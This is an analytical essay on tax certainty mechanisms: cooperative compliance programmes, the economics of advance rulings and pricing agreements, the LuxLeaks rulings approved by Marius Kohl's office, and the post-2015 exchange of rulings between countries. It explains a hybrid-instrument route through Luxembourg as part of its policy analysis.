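If auditors find only 30% of doubtful deductions, the firm is better off outside the programme and will not join, even though joining would save the two sides a combined €300,000 in dispute costs. A 2012 draft of the paper, *When are Enhanced Relationship Tax Compliance Programs Mutually Beneficial?*, describes cases like this, where a programme would benefit society but one side refuses to join. If auditors find 90%, the firm gains €350,000 by joining and the authority gains €550,000. De Simone and colleagues also found that better detection makes a programme more attractive to firms. An authority that stops auditing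 firms outside its programme therefore weakens their reason to join.

The example leaves out the cost of running the programme. According to Eberhartinger and Zieser, the conditions for mutual benefit in the model include that the overall cost is low and that reviewing a firm's positions costs no more in the programme than in a later audit. CAP probably did not meet the second condition in its early years, when each return took more than three times the usual staff time.

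### Is it fair to smaller firms?

Austrian officials are almost certain to audit large businesses for every tax year, so these firms are closer to the 90% row and have good reason to cooperate. A small firm that is seldom audited has much less reason to cooperate. Authorities have therefore designed most programmes for large firms, and critics say this may breach the principle that the law should treat taxpayers equally.

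*Cooperative Compliance in Poland* examines this objection to the Polish programme, which began in July 2020 and is aimed at large taxpayers. A large company in such a programme gets an early answer about a doubtful deduction, while a smaller competitor may have to apply formally for one, or claim the deduction and wait to see whether anyone objects. Even if both pay the same tax, the large company has avoided years of uncertainty.

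Defenders of the programmes reply that authorities may treat taxpayers differently as long as they apply the same law to all of them. Bogenschneider's *Non-Cooperative Compliance in the Corporate Tax Audit* cites a 2019 article by Majdanska and Leigh Pemberton whose title sums up this view, "Different Treatment, Same Outcome". Large companies have more complicated affairs and already take up more of auditors' time, so it makes sense to supervise them differently. The Dutch authority can add that firms without an agreement may also request a prior consultation.

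This reply is convincing where the law is clear, because officials should then reach the same answer for everyone. It is weaker where the law is doubtful, because a company that talks to officials regularly can argue its case before they settle on a view, while a small firm may first hear that view in an audit. Testing the claim of equal outcomes would require comparing how officials resolve the same doubtful question for participants and for other firms, which none of these studies did.

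## Why do so few taxpayers ask for a ruling?

Americans dispute their tax far more often than they ask about it beforehand. In 2007 they filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, while the agency issued 1,436 private letter rulings. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found this puzzling because tax scholars had long called advance rulings indispensable. Givati argues that a taxpayer with a doubtful position usually does better by not asking for a ruling.

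The number of rulings has kept falling. It was 5,782 in 1981, and *Questions the IRS Will Not Answer* (Cauble 2022) gives 777 for 2020. *Winning by Losing* (2025) still puts the annual number in the hundreds. By comparison, IRS lawyers closed 20,313 Tax Court cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Chief Counsel*.

Requests somewhat outnumber rulings. From 2002 to 2006 the IRS received an average of 1,652 ruling requests a year, excluding routine requests to change an accounting method or period, and taxpayers withdrew about 320 of them each year.

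Rulings can be compared with disputes only roughly, because Givati counts doubt about what evidence will satisfy an auditor as legal uncertainty. No ruling could settle whether an auditor will believe a taxpayer's receipts.

### Is it the cost, or the IRS's refusals?

Cost explains only part of the low demand. The IRS issued four times as many rulings in 1981, when it charged no fee, as in 2007. But rulings were fairly rare even in 1981, although disputes were common, and the number hardly changed between 1993 and 2006 although the fee rose. A firm that has already paid for tax advice has also done much of the research a request needs, so a request adds less to its costs. The argument that cost matters little is weaker today, because most applicants pay more than four times the 2007 fee.

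The IRS refuses to rule on many questions, whereas Givati assumes that taxpayers could ask about almost anything, even a very risky deal, on the small chance of a favourable answer. Cauble counted 141 topics on which the IRS would not rule in 2021 and another 63 on which it ordinarily would not. One of these topics is whether a swimming pool's main purpose is medical care, a question the IRS did answer until 1982. Cauble argues that rulings would be especially useful on questions like this, because general guidance cannot settle a point that depends on one taxpayer's facts.

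Taxpayers would therefore have liked to have some of the missing rulings. The narrower corporate rulings that the IRS revived in 2026 may add a few, but Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Cautions on Scope of ‘Significant-Issue’ Ruling Program* (2026) quotes an IRS lawyer saying the agency does not want "to go super-deep" on every issue companies might raise.

### Reasons to keep quiet

When the law allows two readings, a taxpayer can ask for a ruling or file on the reading that results in less tax. Givati finds five strategic reasons not to ask.

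The most obvious reason is the low risk of an audit. In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual returns and 1.2% of corporate ones. Requesting a ruling makes it certain that an official will look at the transaction.

That matters less to large corporations, some of which the IRS audited every year. But an auditor of a huge return will overlook some of its doubtful items, and a corporation that requests a ruling on one draws attention to it.

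Even if an auditor is sure to notice the issue, the taxpayer may prefer the auditor's judgement to that of the more expert lawyers in the national office, because the auditor is more likely to make a mistake. The taxpayer can appeal if the auditor wrongly rejects the reading that lowers the tax, and can stay silent if the auditor wrongly accepts it. Ignoring the cost of an appeal, the taxpayer therefore benefits from more mistakes of both kinds.

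The IRS may also be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because rulings are published and audit results are private. Other taxpayers cannot formally rely on a published ruling, but their lawyers cite it, courts sometimes do too, and the IRS is under pressure to treat similar taxpayers alike. A generous ruling could therefore cost the IRS revenue from many taxpayers.

The last reason is commitment, which Givati illustrates with a deal that earns $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would probably choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000. A different deal would earn the taxpayer $40,000 after tax. After an adverse ruling, the taxpayer would switch to that deal, because going to court over the first would leave only $32,000 on average. A taxpayer who has already completed the first deal can no longer switch, and would go to court because accepting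 the higher tax would leave only $20,000.

The IRS can foresee this. If it fears that a court would set an unfavorable precedent, it may give in to a taxpayer who has already acted, even though it would have had no reason to give in to one who asked first. This is the least convincing of the five explanations, because the IRS has an 80% chance of winning in the example and so would seldom fear going to court.

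Disclosure rules have since given multinationals another reason not to ask for a ruling. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are shying away from rulings and looking for certainty elsewhere.

### Reasons to ask

Givati finds only two strategic advantages in asking for a ruling. One is that the taxpayer avoids the risk of a penalty, commonly 20% of the underpaid tax. But American law rarely penalises a reasonable reading of unclear law, even one with less than an even chance of winning in court, and a taxpayer who relied on professional advice in good faith can often escape the penalty too.

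A taxpayer can also use a ruling request as a threat. If an adverse ruling would make the taxpayer choose another transaction that yields less tax than a favourable ruling would, the IRS may prefer to rule favourably. The threat fails if the alternative would yield just as much.

Taxpayers still ask for rulings on some transactions because a mistake would be so expensive. For example, shareholders who owe tax on a failed spin-off may sue the managers. Spin-offs and certain dealings by private foundations accounted for 123 of the rulings issued in 2007.

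### The decision in numbers

Suppose a firm plans a deal on which €1 million of tax is in doubt. It has a 20% chance of an audit and, if audited, a 40% chance of losing and having to pay the tax plus a 20% penalty. Asking for a ruling costs €50,000 in fees and preparation and carries the same 40% chance of an adverse answer, which the firm would follow.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
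| Not asking, 20% chance of audit | 0.2 × 0.4 × €1,200,000 | €96,000 |
| Asking | 0.4 × €1,000,000 + €50,000 | €450,000 |
| Not asking, certain audit | 0.4 × €1,200,000 | €480,000 |

At a 20% chance of audit, requesting a ruling costs the firm more than four times as much as not requesting one. Requesting becomes cheaper only when the chance of an audit passes about 94%, and only because of the penalty. Without a penalty, even a certain audit would cost €400,000 on average, and the firm would never ask. If Givati is right that penalties seldom apply to arguable positions, then on these figures even a firm that is audited every year has little reason to request a ruling.

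The example treats the firm as indifferent to risk. Not asking leaves an 8% chance of a €1.2 million bill, and a small company that could not survive such a bill might pay to remove that risk. Delay discourages asking, because a buyer or a lender may not wait for the authority. The example also uses the same 40% figure for rulings and audits. If officials are stricter in rulings, asking costs more than the table shows.

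The most important omission is that the firm can drop the deal. Suppose the deal would earn €600,000 without the disputed tax and lose €400,000 with it. After an adverse ruling, the firm would walk away, giving up the €600,000 instead of paying €1 million in tax. The expected cost of asking is then 0.4 × €600,000 + €50,000, or €290,000, and asking is the better choice if the chance of an audit exceeds about 60%.

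### What would a firm pay for a ruling?

*Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2015) bases its model on this option to walk away. A firm knows what a project will earn if the authority accepts its tax treatment, as well as the chance and cost of a refusal. In the basic version, officials always examine the project, whether or not the firm asks for a ruling. The firm cares only about its average profit, and the fee is the only cost of a ruling.

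The table applies the model's formulas to four projects, assuming a 40% chance of a refusal that would cost €10 million. The last column uses a later version of the model, in which an audit may never happen or may miss the problem. A negative figure means the authority would have to pay the firm to ask for a ruling.

| Profit if the authority accepts the treatment | Without a ruling | Most the firm would pay | Most it would pay if officials miss half of such problems |
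|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | Drops the project | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| €4 million | On the borderline | €2.4 million | €0.4 million |
| €7 million | Goes ahead | €1.2 million | −€0.8 million |
| €12 million | Goes ahead | Nothing | −€2 million |

The firm with the €12 million project would go ahead whatever the answer, so a ruling is worthless to it. The €7 million project would lose €3 million if the ruling were refused, and a 40% chance of avoiding that loss is worth €1.2 million. The €1 million project is too risky without a ruling, but asking for one gives the firm a 60% chance of earning €1 million, which is worth €0.6 million. Rulings are worth most for middling projects that are profitable only if the tax treatment is favourable. When officials are likely to miss the problem, the firms that still want a ruling are mainly those that would not invest without one.

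Diller and colleagues also calculate the fee that would maximise a tax authority's revenue. When profits are spread evenly between zero and the cost of a refusal, that fee is €2.4 million in this example. This is the most any firm would pay, so practically nobody asks for a ruling. A lower fee would let some small projects go ahead and pay tax, but adverse rulings would stop equally many larger projects that would otherwise have gone ahead and paid more.

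The authority gains from a lower fee if requests save it enough audit work or reveal problems its auditors would have missed. An authority that also cares about investors' profits would offer free rulings only if it valued a euro of those profits more than twice as much as a euro of public spending.

These results are for the case where tax is the only uncertainty. *How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty?* (Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane, 2025) extends the analysis to projects whose earnings are also uncertain.

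### Why Luxembourg's rulings were popular

Different incentives led many companies to seek rulings in Luxembourg. The documents leaked in 2014 contained 548 rulings for more than 350 companies, a large number for a country of little more than half a million people. This is not an annual figure, so it cannot be compared directly with the American count.

Diller and colleagues attribute the demand for rulings in Luxembourg to the kind of investment involved. A multinational that sent its loans through the country typically gained only the tax treatment, which was very uncertain without a ruling. A ruling is most valuable in such cases, because the whole structure would be pointless if the tax authority refused that treatment.

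The threat Givati describes would also have been unusually strong. If Luxembourg had refused, the company could have taken its loans to another country, and Luxembourg would have collected nothing. The IRS is less likely to lose a manufacturer whose factories and customers are already in the United States.

### Why more firms want pricing agreements

Givati thought the same disadvantages applied to advance pricing agreements (APAs) and predicted no significant growth in applications. That forecast has proved less accurate. The IRS never received more than 120 applications in a year up to 2007, but it received 178 in 2025. *The Economics of Advance Pricing Agreements* (Becker, Davies and Jakobs, 2014) reports that the number of agreements in force across the main countries that offer them rose from 758 in 2009 to 2,055 in 2012.

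A likely reason is that multinationals expect officials to examine their transfer prices. In an Ernst & Young survey that Becker and colleagues cite, two thirds of the companies had been through an audit in 2010, up from 52% in 2007. In an earlier survey, 40% of price adjustments led to double taxation.

In their model, a multinational is certain to be audited, and both it and the two governments that tax it care only about average results. The company invests first, and the governments then negotiate over how to divide its profit. If they fail to agree, each taxes the whole profit, which does some damage to that government's reputation with other investors. The more the company earns, the more tempting it is to tax the whole profit.

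Suppose two countries tax profit at 25% and 10%, and a damaged reputation would cost each of them €10 million of taxable profit. The governments will then agree on how to divide the company's profit as long as it is no more than €20 million. A company that could earn €24 million would keep €15.6 million after double taxation, but €16.5 million if it held its profit down to €20 million, so it does less business. Earning the full amount and paying tax twice is worthwhile only above about €25.4 million.

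An advance pricing agreement (APA) removes a company's reason to hold back investment, because the governments commit to a pricing method before the company invests. The extra profit can leave the company and both governments better off, and since each can refuse, they sign only if none expects to lose. Some useful agreements still fail, because a government may prefer to keep the chance of taxing a very profitable company in full, and because the company knows more about its prospects than the officials do.

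The model at first leaves out negotiating costs. Once they are included, a fee can help by discouraging companies with little to gain. In the published version, Becker, Davies and Jakobs (2017) also conclude that APAs may increase the profit shifted to the low-tax country and mostly do not let authorities work with fewer auditors.

### Who chooses to ask?

A voluntary channel mainly attracts firms that expect a favourable answer and firms that expect an audit anyway. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of audit, a firm that puts the risk of an adverse answer at 40% pays €354,000 more on average by asking than by keeping quiet. A firm that puts the risk at 5% pays only €88,000 more. If each would pay €100,000 for peace of mind, only the firm that is more confident of a favourable answer would ask.

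Officials also worry about a different kind of selection. Cauble quotes the legal scholar Kyle Logue, who suggests that the IRS avoids questions of fact partly because it lacks the staff to answer them without attracting the wrong applicants. If officials cannot check the facts before they answer, a taxpayer with a weak case has the most to gain from a flattering account of them.

The authority therefore receives the fewest requests from firms that hold very doubtful positions and rarely face an audit. Reducing the cost of a request through lower fees or AI drafting would not persuade the firm in the example to ask, because asking would cost it €400,000 on average even if the application were free. A somewhat higher penalty would not persuade it either. At a 20% chance of audit, the penalty would have to exceed four and a half times the tax before the firm preferred to ask.

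## What did the LuxLeaks rulings show about capture?

The documents leaked in 2014 suggest that the Luxembourg office issuing the rulings approved advisers' requests quickly and with little checking. This looks like capture, in which a public body comes to serve those it deals with instead of the public it acts for. The term may not fit, though, because Luxembourg's own public gained from the rulings.

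### What the journalists published

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published their first stories on 5 November 2014. According to ICIJ's *Leaked documents expose global companies' secret tax deals*, more than 80 journalists from 26 countries reviewed nearly 28,000 pages. They named 343 companies, including Pepsi, IKEA and FedEx. The consortium put the 548 rulings online in a database, *Explore the Documents* (2014).

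Most of the papers came from the Luxembourg office of PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms. *The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven* (Lederman, 2024) describes how they leaked. Antoine Deltour, a former junior auditor at PwC, gave them to the French journalist Édouard Perrin, who used some in a television programme in May 2012 and later worked with ICIJ. Raphaël Halet, who also worked at PwC, gave Perrin more documents. In December 2014 ICIJ released a smaller batch of rulings, which had been sought by firms including Deloitte, Ernst & Young and KPMG (ICIJ, 2014).

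Marian (2017) coded 172 of the rulings in *The State Administration of International Tax Avoidance*, the closest study of the documents. The rulings date from March 2003 to September 2010, but 140 are from the last two years of that period, and PwC submitted all but two. Almost half were for investment vehicles such as private equity funds, although the headlines were about well-known companies.

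### One office and one signature

Luxembourg's rulings were based on an internal memorandum of August 1989, a few typed pages that allowed tax offices to give binding advice on precisely described facts. Rulings were free and confidential. Most came from Sociétés 6, the office for financial and holding companies. Its head, Marius Kohl, had about 50 staff but decided requests by himself. He gave all the approvals in Marian's sample. Kohl probably ran the office for 22 years, the figure Lederman takes from a Wall Street Journal interview with him, though Marian writes 32.

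The company's adviser wrote a letter describing the deal and explaining how Luxembourg law should apply to it. Kohl added no analysis and replied with a stamp or a one-page form letter confirming that the contents complied with the law and administrative practice. The IRS also asks some applicants to draft their rulings, but its lawyers publish their reasoning.

Of the 170 rulings with known dates, Kohl approved 68 on the day the adviser submitted them and half of the 170 within five days. On 21 April 2010 he approved at least twelve. Even if he did nothing else in an eight-hour day, he had at most 40 minutes on average for each request, and requests typically ran to between 20 and 100 pages.

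Halet later testified that PwC prepared 30 to 40 requests every Wednesday, sent them to Kohl on a memory stick and got most of them back the same day. The court could not easily check this, because Kohl did not attend, citing ill health, and another tax official refused to describe how the office worked. Lederman therefore checked the dates in Marian's data and found that 126 of the 172 requests fell on a Wednesday. This supports Halet's account of a routine, but not the number of requests he gave. His claim that PwC kept government letterhead for printing the final versions is harder to check.

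Luxembourg's finance ministry replied that companies usually explained complex deals at a meeting before they applied, and that officials then reviewed each file thoroughly. Marian's data support the first claim. Half of the 98 cases with a known date of first contact took more than two months from that contact to approval, and most of that time passed before the formal request. In eleven cases, however, Kohl approved the request on the day the adviser first approached him. He may have raised objections at the preliminary meetings, and advisers may have changed their plans in response, but outsiders can't tell because the files contain no record of what he said.

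Kohl gave his only known interview shortly before the leak. The Tax Justice Network's *Juncker invites himself to LuxLeaks hearing* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Sometimes it's easier if you only have to ask one person." Asked how he checked companies' transfer prices, he licked his thumb, held it in the air, and said there was no way to verify them. He also said his superiors had never questioned his approach. Those superiors included Jean-Claude Juncker, who was finance minister for two decades and prime minister for most of that time.

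Members of the European Parliament wanted to question both men, and their committee was still trying to reach Kohl in June 2015. Juncker, by then president of the European Commission, told them he did not know about a page missing from a 1997 report on tax fraud by the Luxembourg politician Jeannot Krecké. Two weeks later he sent the page to one of the members. In it, Krecké accepted the office's pragmatic approach but advised the minister to follow its agreements a little more closely. Juncker had reportedly received one of only three complete copies of the report. Lederman could not establish whether Juncker acted on the advice.

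Until after the leak, other governments were not routinely told about rulings that affected their revenue. In 2007 the OECD listed Luxembourg as a country that did not issue private rulings. Krecké said he had withheld the page because he did not want to start an international discussion of rulings while Luxembourg held the EU presidency. This record is hard to reconcile with the finance ministry's claim, reported in Treasury & Risk's *Disney, Skype Among New Tax Deal Revelations in Lux* (2014), that rulings "are not, and never have been, secret".

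### The cost of breaking secrecy

Luxembourg prosecuted Deltour, Halet and Perrin. Only Halet's conviction survived the appeals, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *BREAKING NEWS Long-awaited Decision in LuxLeaks Case* (2023). He had disclosed 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, according to the Finnish Bar Association's *EIT:n suuri jaosto* (2023). The Luxembourg courts awarded his former employer a symbolic euro in damages.

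Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. He lost in May 2021, with two judges dissenting. *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg* (Voorhoof, 2023) describes how the ruling alarmed experts on whistleblowing and press freedom. Halet then asked the court's Grand Chamber to rehear the case, and on 14 February 2023 it found in his favour by twelve votes to five.

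In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights objected that the Luxembourg courts had interpreted the public interest in the documents too narrowly and had weighed only the harm to PwC against it. The judges accepted that Halet had taken data and broken professional secrecy, and that PwC's clients had also suffered. They still thought the public interest outweighed all of this, because the documents had made an essential contribution to a debate already under way in Luxembourg and Europe.

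The judgment came more than eight years after the main leak. For most of that time, an employee thinking of exposing similar rulings would have seen Halet lose in court. Lederman, citing Marian, found no record that Luxembourg ever investigated Sociétés 6.

### How to send €100 million through Luxembourg

The most common arrangement in Marian's sample, found in 140 of the 172 rulings, routed money through Luxembourg from an investor in one country to a business in another. Suppose a parent company wants to invest €100 million in a factory abroad that will pay it €5 million a year. Both countries tax profits at 30%.

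One of the two countries collects tax whether the parent lends the money directly or buys shares. If it lends the money, the factory deducts the €5 million as interest, and the parent pays €1.5 million in tax on it. If it buys shares, the factory pays €1.5 million in tax on its profit, and the parent receives the rest as a dividend, which many countries exempt from tax.

To avoid both taxes, the parent sets up a company in Luxembourg:

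1. The parent gives the Luxembourg company €100 million in return for a hybrid instrument, which has features of both a loan and shares. For example, it may pay a small fixed rate of interest plus a share of the profits.
2. The Luxembourg company lends the €100 million to the factory as an ordinary loan. The factory pays €5 million of interest and deducts it from its taxable profit.
3. The Luxembourg company keeps €125,000 and pays the other €4.875 million to the parent. Luxembourg treats this payment as interest, so the company can deduct it.
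4. The parent's country looks at the same payment, sees that it depends on profits, and exempts it as a dividend.

The €125,000 is 0.125% of the amount lent, the margin for this size of loan in a 2008 ruling for Doughty Hanson, a British private equity firm. At Luxembourg's rate of about 29%, the tax on it is €36,250.

| Route | Tax in factory's country | Tax in Luxembourg | Tax in parent's country | Total |
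|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loan | €0 | – | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Direct purchase of shares | €1.5 million | – | €0 | €1.5 million |
| Through Luxembourg, instrument treated as debt | €0 | €36,250 | €0 | €36,250 |
| Through Luxembourg, instrument treated as shares | €0 | €1.45 million | €0 | €1.45 million |

*Ignoring withholding taxes and the cost of advice.*

Only the third step needed a ruling. The factory's deduction and the parent's exemption depended on the laws of their own countries, but the Luxembourg company could deduct its payment only if Luxembourg accepted the hybrid instrument as debt. If officials had treated it as shares, the group would have owed €1.45 million there and saved almost nothing. Without a ruling, the group would have risked nearly the whole saving every year it filed.

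With the ruling, the effective tax rate on the €5 million is 0.7%. The Center for Public Integrity's *Brand-name companies' secret Luxembourg tax deals revealed* (2014) similarly reports that some firms paid effective rates below 1% on profits they moved into Luxembourg. In the example, another country loses about €41 for every euro Luxembourg collects.

The group also needed Kohl to relax a rule against excessive borrowing. Luxembourg's tax administration normally allowed companies no more than €85 of debt for every €15 of equity, and the company in the example has almost no equity. Advisers sought assurances on this rule for 94 companies in Marian's sample, but only 18 met the limit. Kohl cleared nearly all the others. The usual argument was that a company which passed on only what it received posed no real credit risk, so its debt should not count. Marian objects that if the instrument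 was not real debt, the company should not have deducted interest on it.

Some rulings went further. Dean Foods, an American company, got one on the day it applied, before the terms of its loan had been settled. Luxembourg agreed to tax Argan Capital on a margin of 0.125% when the company was earning 0.269%. In 13 cases where investments had gone badly, owners asked to cancel what they had called debt and to have the cancellation treated as a contribution of capital, because cancelling a debt normally gives the borrower taxable income.

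### What the rulings were worth to companies

*Tax Avoidance through Advance Tax Rulings* (Overesch and Huesecken, 2019) found that after obtaining a Luxembourg ruling, firms had lower worldwide tax rates than other firms. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, the paper compared 70 firms named in the leak with 303 others similar in size, profitability, debt, research spending and other respects. The rulings were associated with an effective tax rate about 3.4 percentage points lower, or €34 million less tax a year for a firm earning €1 billion.

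Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot fully account for how willing a firm is to avoid tax. A firm that went to Luxembourg may also have been using other schemes elsewhere, and those may explain some of the 3.4 points. The study also measures only what happened after firms got rulings, so it doesn't show whether they paid more tax once the rulings became public.

Nesbitt, Outslay and Persson (2017) found in *The Relation between Tax Risk and Firm Value* that investors reacted positively, on average, to news that a firm was in the leak, although earlier studies had found negative reactions when firms were linked to other tax shelters. They attribute this to investors learning that the firms had made their tax savings safer by getting rulings. An essay by Hüsecken, Overesch and Tassius, in Tassius's doctoral thesis, also found that revealing tax avoidance raised a firm's value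 when there was no threat of back taxes or penalties.

These reactions suggest that investors expected the rulings to hold, even though the European Commission was already investigating some of them as possible illegal state aid. They also suggest that exposure alone is a weak deterrent, at least for companies whose shareholders care more about the tax bill than about the publicity.

### Was it capture?

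Kohl's office brought in money for Luxembourg, whereas a captured tax office would normally cost its own country money. Quartz's *How the tax wizard of Luxembourg made corporate burdens disappear* credits him with helping to secure €1.2 billion of tax a year, or about €2,200 for each inhabitant.

That makes it plausible that the state was knowingly competing for business. Luxembourg had turned to finance after its steel industry collapsed in the 1970s. Krecké's missing page mentioned the Netherlands as a pioneer in using rulings to attract multinationals, and Dutch advisers had begun moving to Luxembourg when their own government tightened its rulings around 1990. The margins in the Doughty Hanson ruling also look like a volume discount, since a group that sent €1 billion through Luxembourg instead of €100 million would pay only five times as much tax.

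Marian thinks this was worse than ordinary tax competition, in which a country cuts its taxes to attract factories or offices. Here the factory stayed in its own country, and Luxembourg took a fee for helping the owner avoid that country's tax. He calls this "arbitrage manufacturing", because Luxembourg created a mismatch between tax systems that the investor could not have found by investing directly.

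It is less certain that ministers directed any of this. In 2015 the finance ministry told a parliamentary committee that it could not trace who had first proposed the 1989 memorandum. In 2010 the Big Four firms, worried that the memorandum was too weak a legal basis, gave the finance minister a draft law, but nothing came of it. One might expect a government with a deliberate policy to have given it a stronger legal basis. But informality also had advantages. The Luxembourg tax lawyer Alain Steichen argued at the time that the more rules the country gave itself, the more open it was to attack.

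The best evidence for capture concerns Kohl. Halet said news of his retirement caused tension at PwC, where people wanted to get as many rulings as possible before he left. They evidently believed the answers depended on him. The legal scholar Fatima Chaouche found that the administration began to reverse some earlier rulings in November 2013, a month after he retired and a year before LuxLeaks. If ministers had set the policy, or the law had clearly required those answers, a change of official should have mattered less. But French television had broadcast some of the rulings in 2012, so his successors had their own reasons to be careful.

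An official who regularly meets the same advisers and hears only their side may come to see their reading of the law as the natural one. Capture of this kind does not require bribery, and Lederman's history does not allege any. Ten people accounted for almost half of the advisers' signatures in Marian's sample. Steichen said that Kohl was always careful to follow the law but took the business-friendly reading if he could.

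A lack of staff would explain why Kohl checked so little, but not why he said yes. By 2014 Sociétés 6 was responsible for about 50,000 companies, or 1,000 for each employee. In *Die Rulings machten keinen Sinn*, a 2016 interview in Luxemburger Wort, Marian complained that everyone was discussing state aid and secrecy and nobody was asking how one person could approve so many rulings. But the IRS is short of staff too, and it makes applicants wait or declines to rule. The shortage was also at least partly Luxembourg's own choice, because a government earning over a billion euros a year from these companies could have hired more people.

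Luxembourg's defenders say that it only applied generous rules. ICIJ itself describes the deals as legal in Luxembourg, and Juncker blamed the savings on differences between European countries' tax laws. Loyens & Loeff's *Amazon and Fiat rulings define new, more contentious tax era* argues that later EU court judgments confirmed that Luxembourg's practices met European standards. The firm has an interest, however, because it sought such rulings itself. Even Kohl's departures from the debt limit may have been lawful, since the limit was an administrative practice, not a statute.

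What Luxembourg told the European Commission weakens this defence. In 2002 the Commission investigated an earlier scheme of fixed margins, and Luxembourg replied that it had withdrawn the scheme in 1996. The Commission found that the scheme had been illegal state aid but took no further action, noting that its benefits had ended in 2001. Marian found that Kohl was still approving margins of the same kind years later, some of them lower than the old scheme allowed. The ministry either did not know what its own office was doing or knew and did not disclose it.

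| Account | What would support it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Captured office | Kohl gave answers that ministers or other officials would have refused | His successors reversed some rulings soon after he left |
| State competing for business | Ministers set or approved the terms to attract companies | Krecké's report told ministers about the practice; their response is unclear |
| Too few staff | Mistakes went both ways, and fell when officials had more time | Luxembourg rejected no requests for EU pricing agreements in 2012 or 2013 |
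| Lawful application of generous rules | The same facts got the same answer, whoever asked | Kohl treated interest-free loans as debt or as equity, as applicants requested |

The leaked files cannot settle the question, because ICIJ's database contains only rulings that Kohl approved. Marian's finding that he refused none of them is therefore weak evidence of how often he refused requests. The most useful evidence would be the requests that he rejected or advisers withdrew, notes of his meetings with advisers, and his correspondence with the ministry. Researchers could also remove the companies' names from the old requests and ask tax officials elsewhere how they would have ruled under Luxembourg law.

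On present evidence, the state was most likely content to profit from an office it did not examine closely. The office may also have been captured, but ministers had little reason to find out while it was bringing in so much money.

### What made the rulings possible

Letting applicants draft their own rulings was probably the least harmful feature. It reduces the work for a small office, and it can be safe if officials test the draft. Luxembourg's officials often could not. Of 124 requests that asked how to classify a financial instrument, only about half included its full terms. The office relied on the rule that a ruling is not binding if the facts are wrong, but that rule gives little protection if nobody checks the facts later.

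Having a single approver made the system fast and predictable, which would suit a state competing for business, but it also meant advisers had only one person to win over. Having many approvers does not solve the problem by itself. In the Netherlands in the 1970s, individual inspectors gave rulings, and advisers took the same question to several of them to find the most favourable answer, so the Dutch government centralised the work in one team. Kohl lacked a colleague who had to agree with him, or a superior who regularly read what he had signed.

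Secrecy mattered whichever account is right. It would have hidden favouritism if the office was captured, and mistakes if it was overworked. If Luxembourg was competing with other states, secrecy would have hidden the terms it offered from the countries losing revenue. Even if Kohl was applying the law correctly, secrecy meant that nobody who disagreed with his reading could challenge it. The company had no reason to appeal against a favourable ruling, and the factory's country did not know the ruling existed.

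The most important feature of the LuxLeaks rulings was that other countries lost the revenue. When the IRS gives an overgenerous ruling on a domestic deal, the US Treasury loses the money and has a reason to ask why. In a bilateral pricing agreement, the second country's officials can object. In Luxembourg, the company, its adviser and the tax office all gained from a generous ruling, and the governments that lost revenue had no part in the decision.

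## What safeguards were added to rulings, and do they work?

The countries that lost revenue through Luxembourg could not object to its rulings because they did not know about them. Governments now send each other information about rulings, and the European Commission has challenged some rulings as illegal subsidies. The Netherlands and the UK have changed who must approve a decision. These safeguards make it harder to grant favours in secret, but there is little evidence so far that they increase tax revenue.

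### Telling the other countries

In December 2015 the EU amended its directive on cooperation between tax authorities. Member states must now upload a summary of each cross-border ruling and advance pricing agreement to a central directory that all of them can read. The OECD agreed a similar rule the same year, as Action 5 of its project against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), the practice of moving profits to low-tax places.

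The OECD rule covers five kinds of ruling that could cost another country revenue. They include pricing agreements made with only one tax authority, rulings that reduce taxable profit, and "conduit" rulings on money that passes through one group company to another. In the earlier example, Luxembourg would now have to tell both the factory's country and the parent's country about the hybrid instrument.

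The other country at first receives only a summary of the ruling. To get the full text, its officials must show that the ruling is likely to matter for their own tax assessments. They must also have tried to get it from the taxpayer, or explain why asking would endanger an investigation, according to EY's *OECD publishes 'Revised BEPS Action 5 Transparency Framework on Tax Rulings'* (2025).

Countries do send the summaries. The OECD's *Harmful Tax Practices* reports that more than 28,500 rulings were covered by the rule by the end of 2024. These led to more than 64,000 exchanges, because one ruling can affect several countries. Exchanges peaked at about 14,000 in 2017, when countries were still working through old rulings, and fell to about 5,500 in 2024. Before 2016, EU member states told each other almost nothing about their rulings.

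The receiving countries have made much less use of the information. For *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021), the European Court of Auditors visited Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain and picked ten items from the rulings directory in each. National officials had matched 36 of the 50 items to a taxpayer, then sent ten of those to local tax offices and loaded the other 26 into a central database. They had used only two of the 50 to follow up on someone's tax.

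The summaries were part of the problem, because many did not name the taxpayer and some gave too little detail for a reader to understand the ruling. Suppose an official in the factory's country reads that a Luxembourg company "has agreed the tax treatment of a financial instrument". To get the full text, the official has to show that the ruling matters, but the summary gives too little information to tell.

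The auditors' sample was small, chosen by risk rather than at random, and drawn from the system's first years. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) found that member states used exchanged tax data considerably more between 2018 and 2023, although summaries of rulings still lacked detail. The Commission estimated that all the exchanges brought benefits of about €6.8 billion a year. It attributed €5.6 billion to country-by-country reports and €1.2 billion to data on income and bank accounts, leaving none attributed to rulings.

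Exchanging rulings may still be useful. Officials usually combine a summary with other information, so they can rarely say which source led them to the extra tax. A company may also decide not to request an aggressive ruling because it knows that officials in the factory's country will learn of it. An audit of how officials use the summaries would not detect that effect.

The OECD revised its rule in September 2025. Countries now have guidance on writing a useful summary, and the form has optional fields for figures from tax returns and accounts. But countries have six months to send the summary instead of three, and other countries will review most of them every three years instead of annually. Better summaries would help if officials read them, and they would matter more than the longer deadline, which probably makes little difference because auditors usually examine a return much later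 than that.

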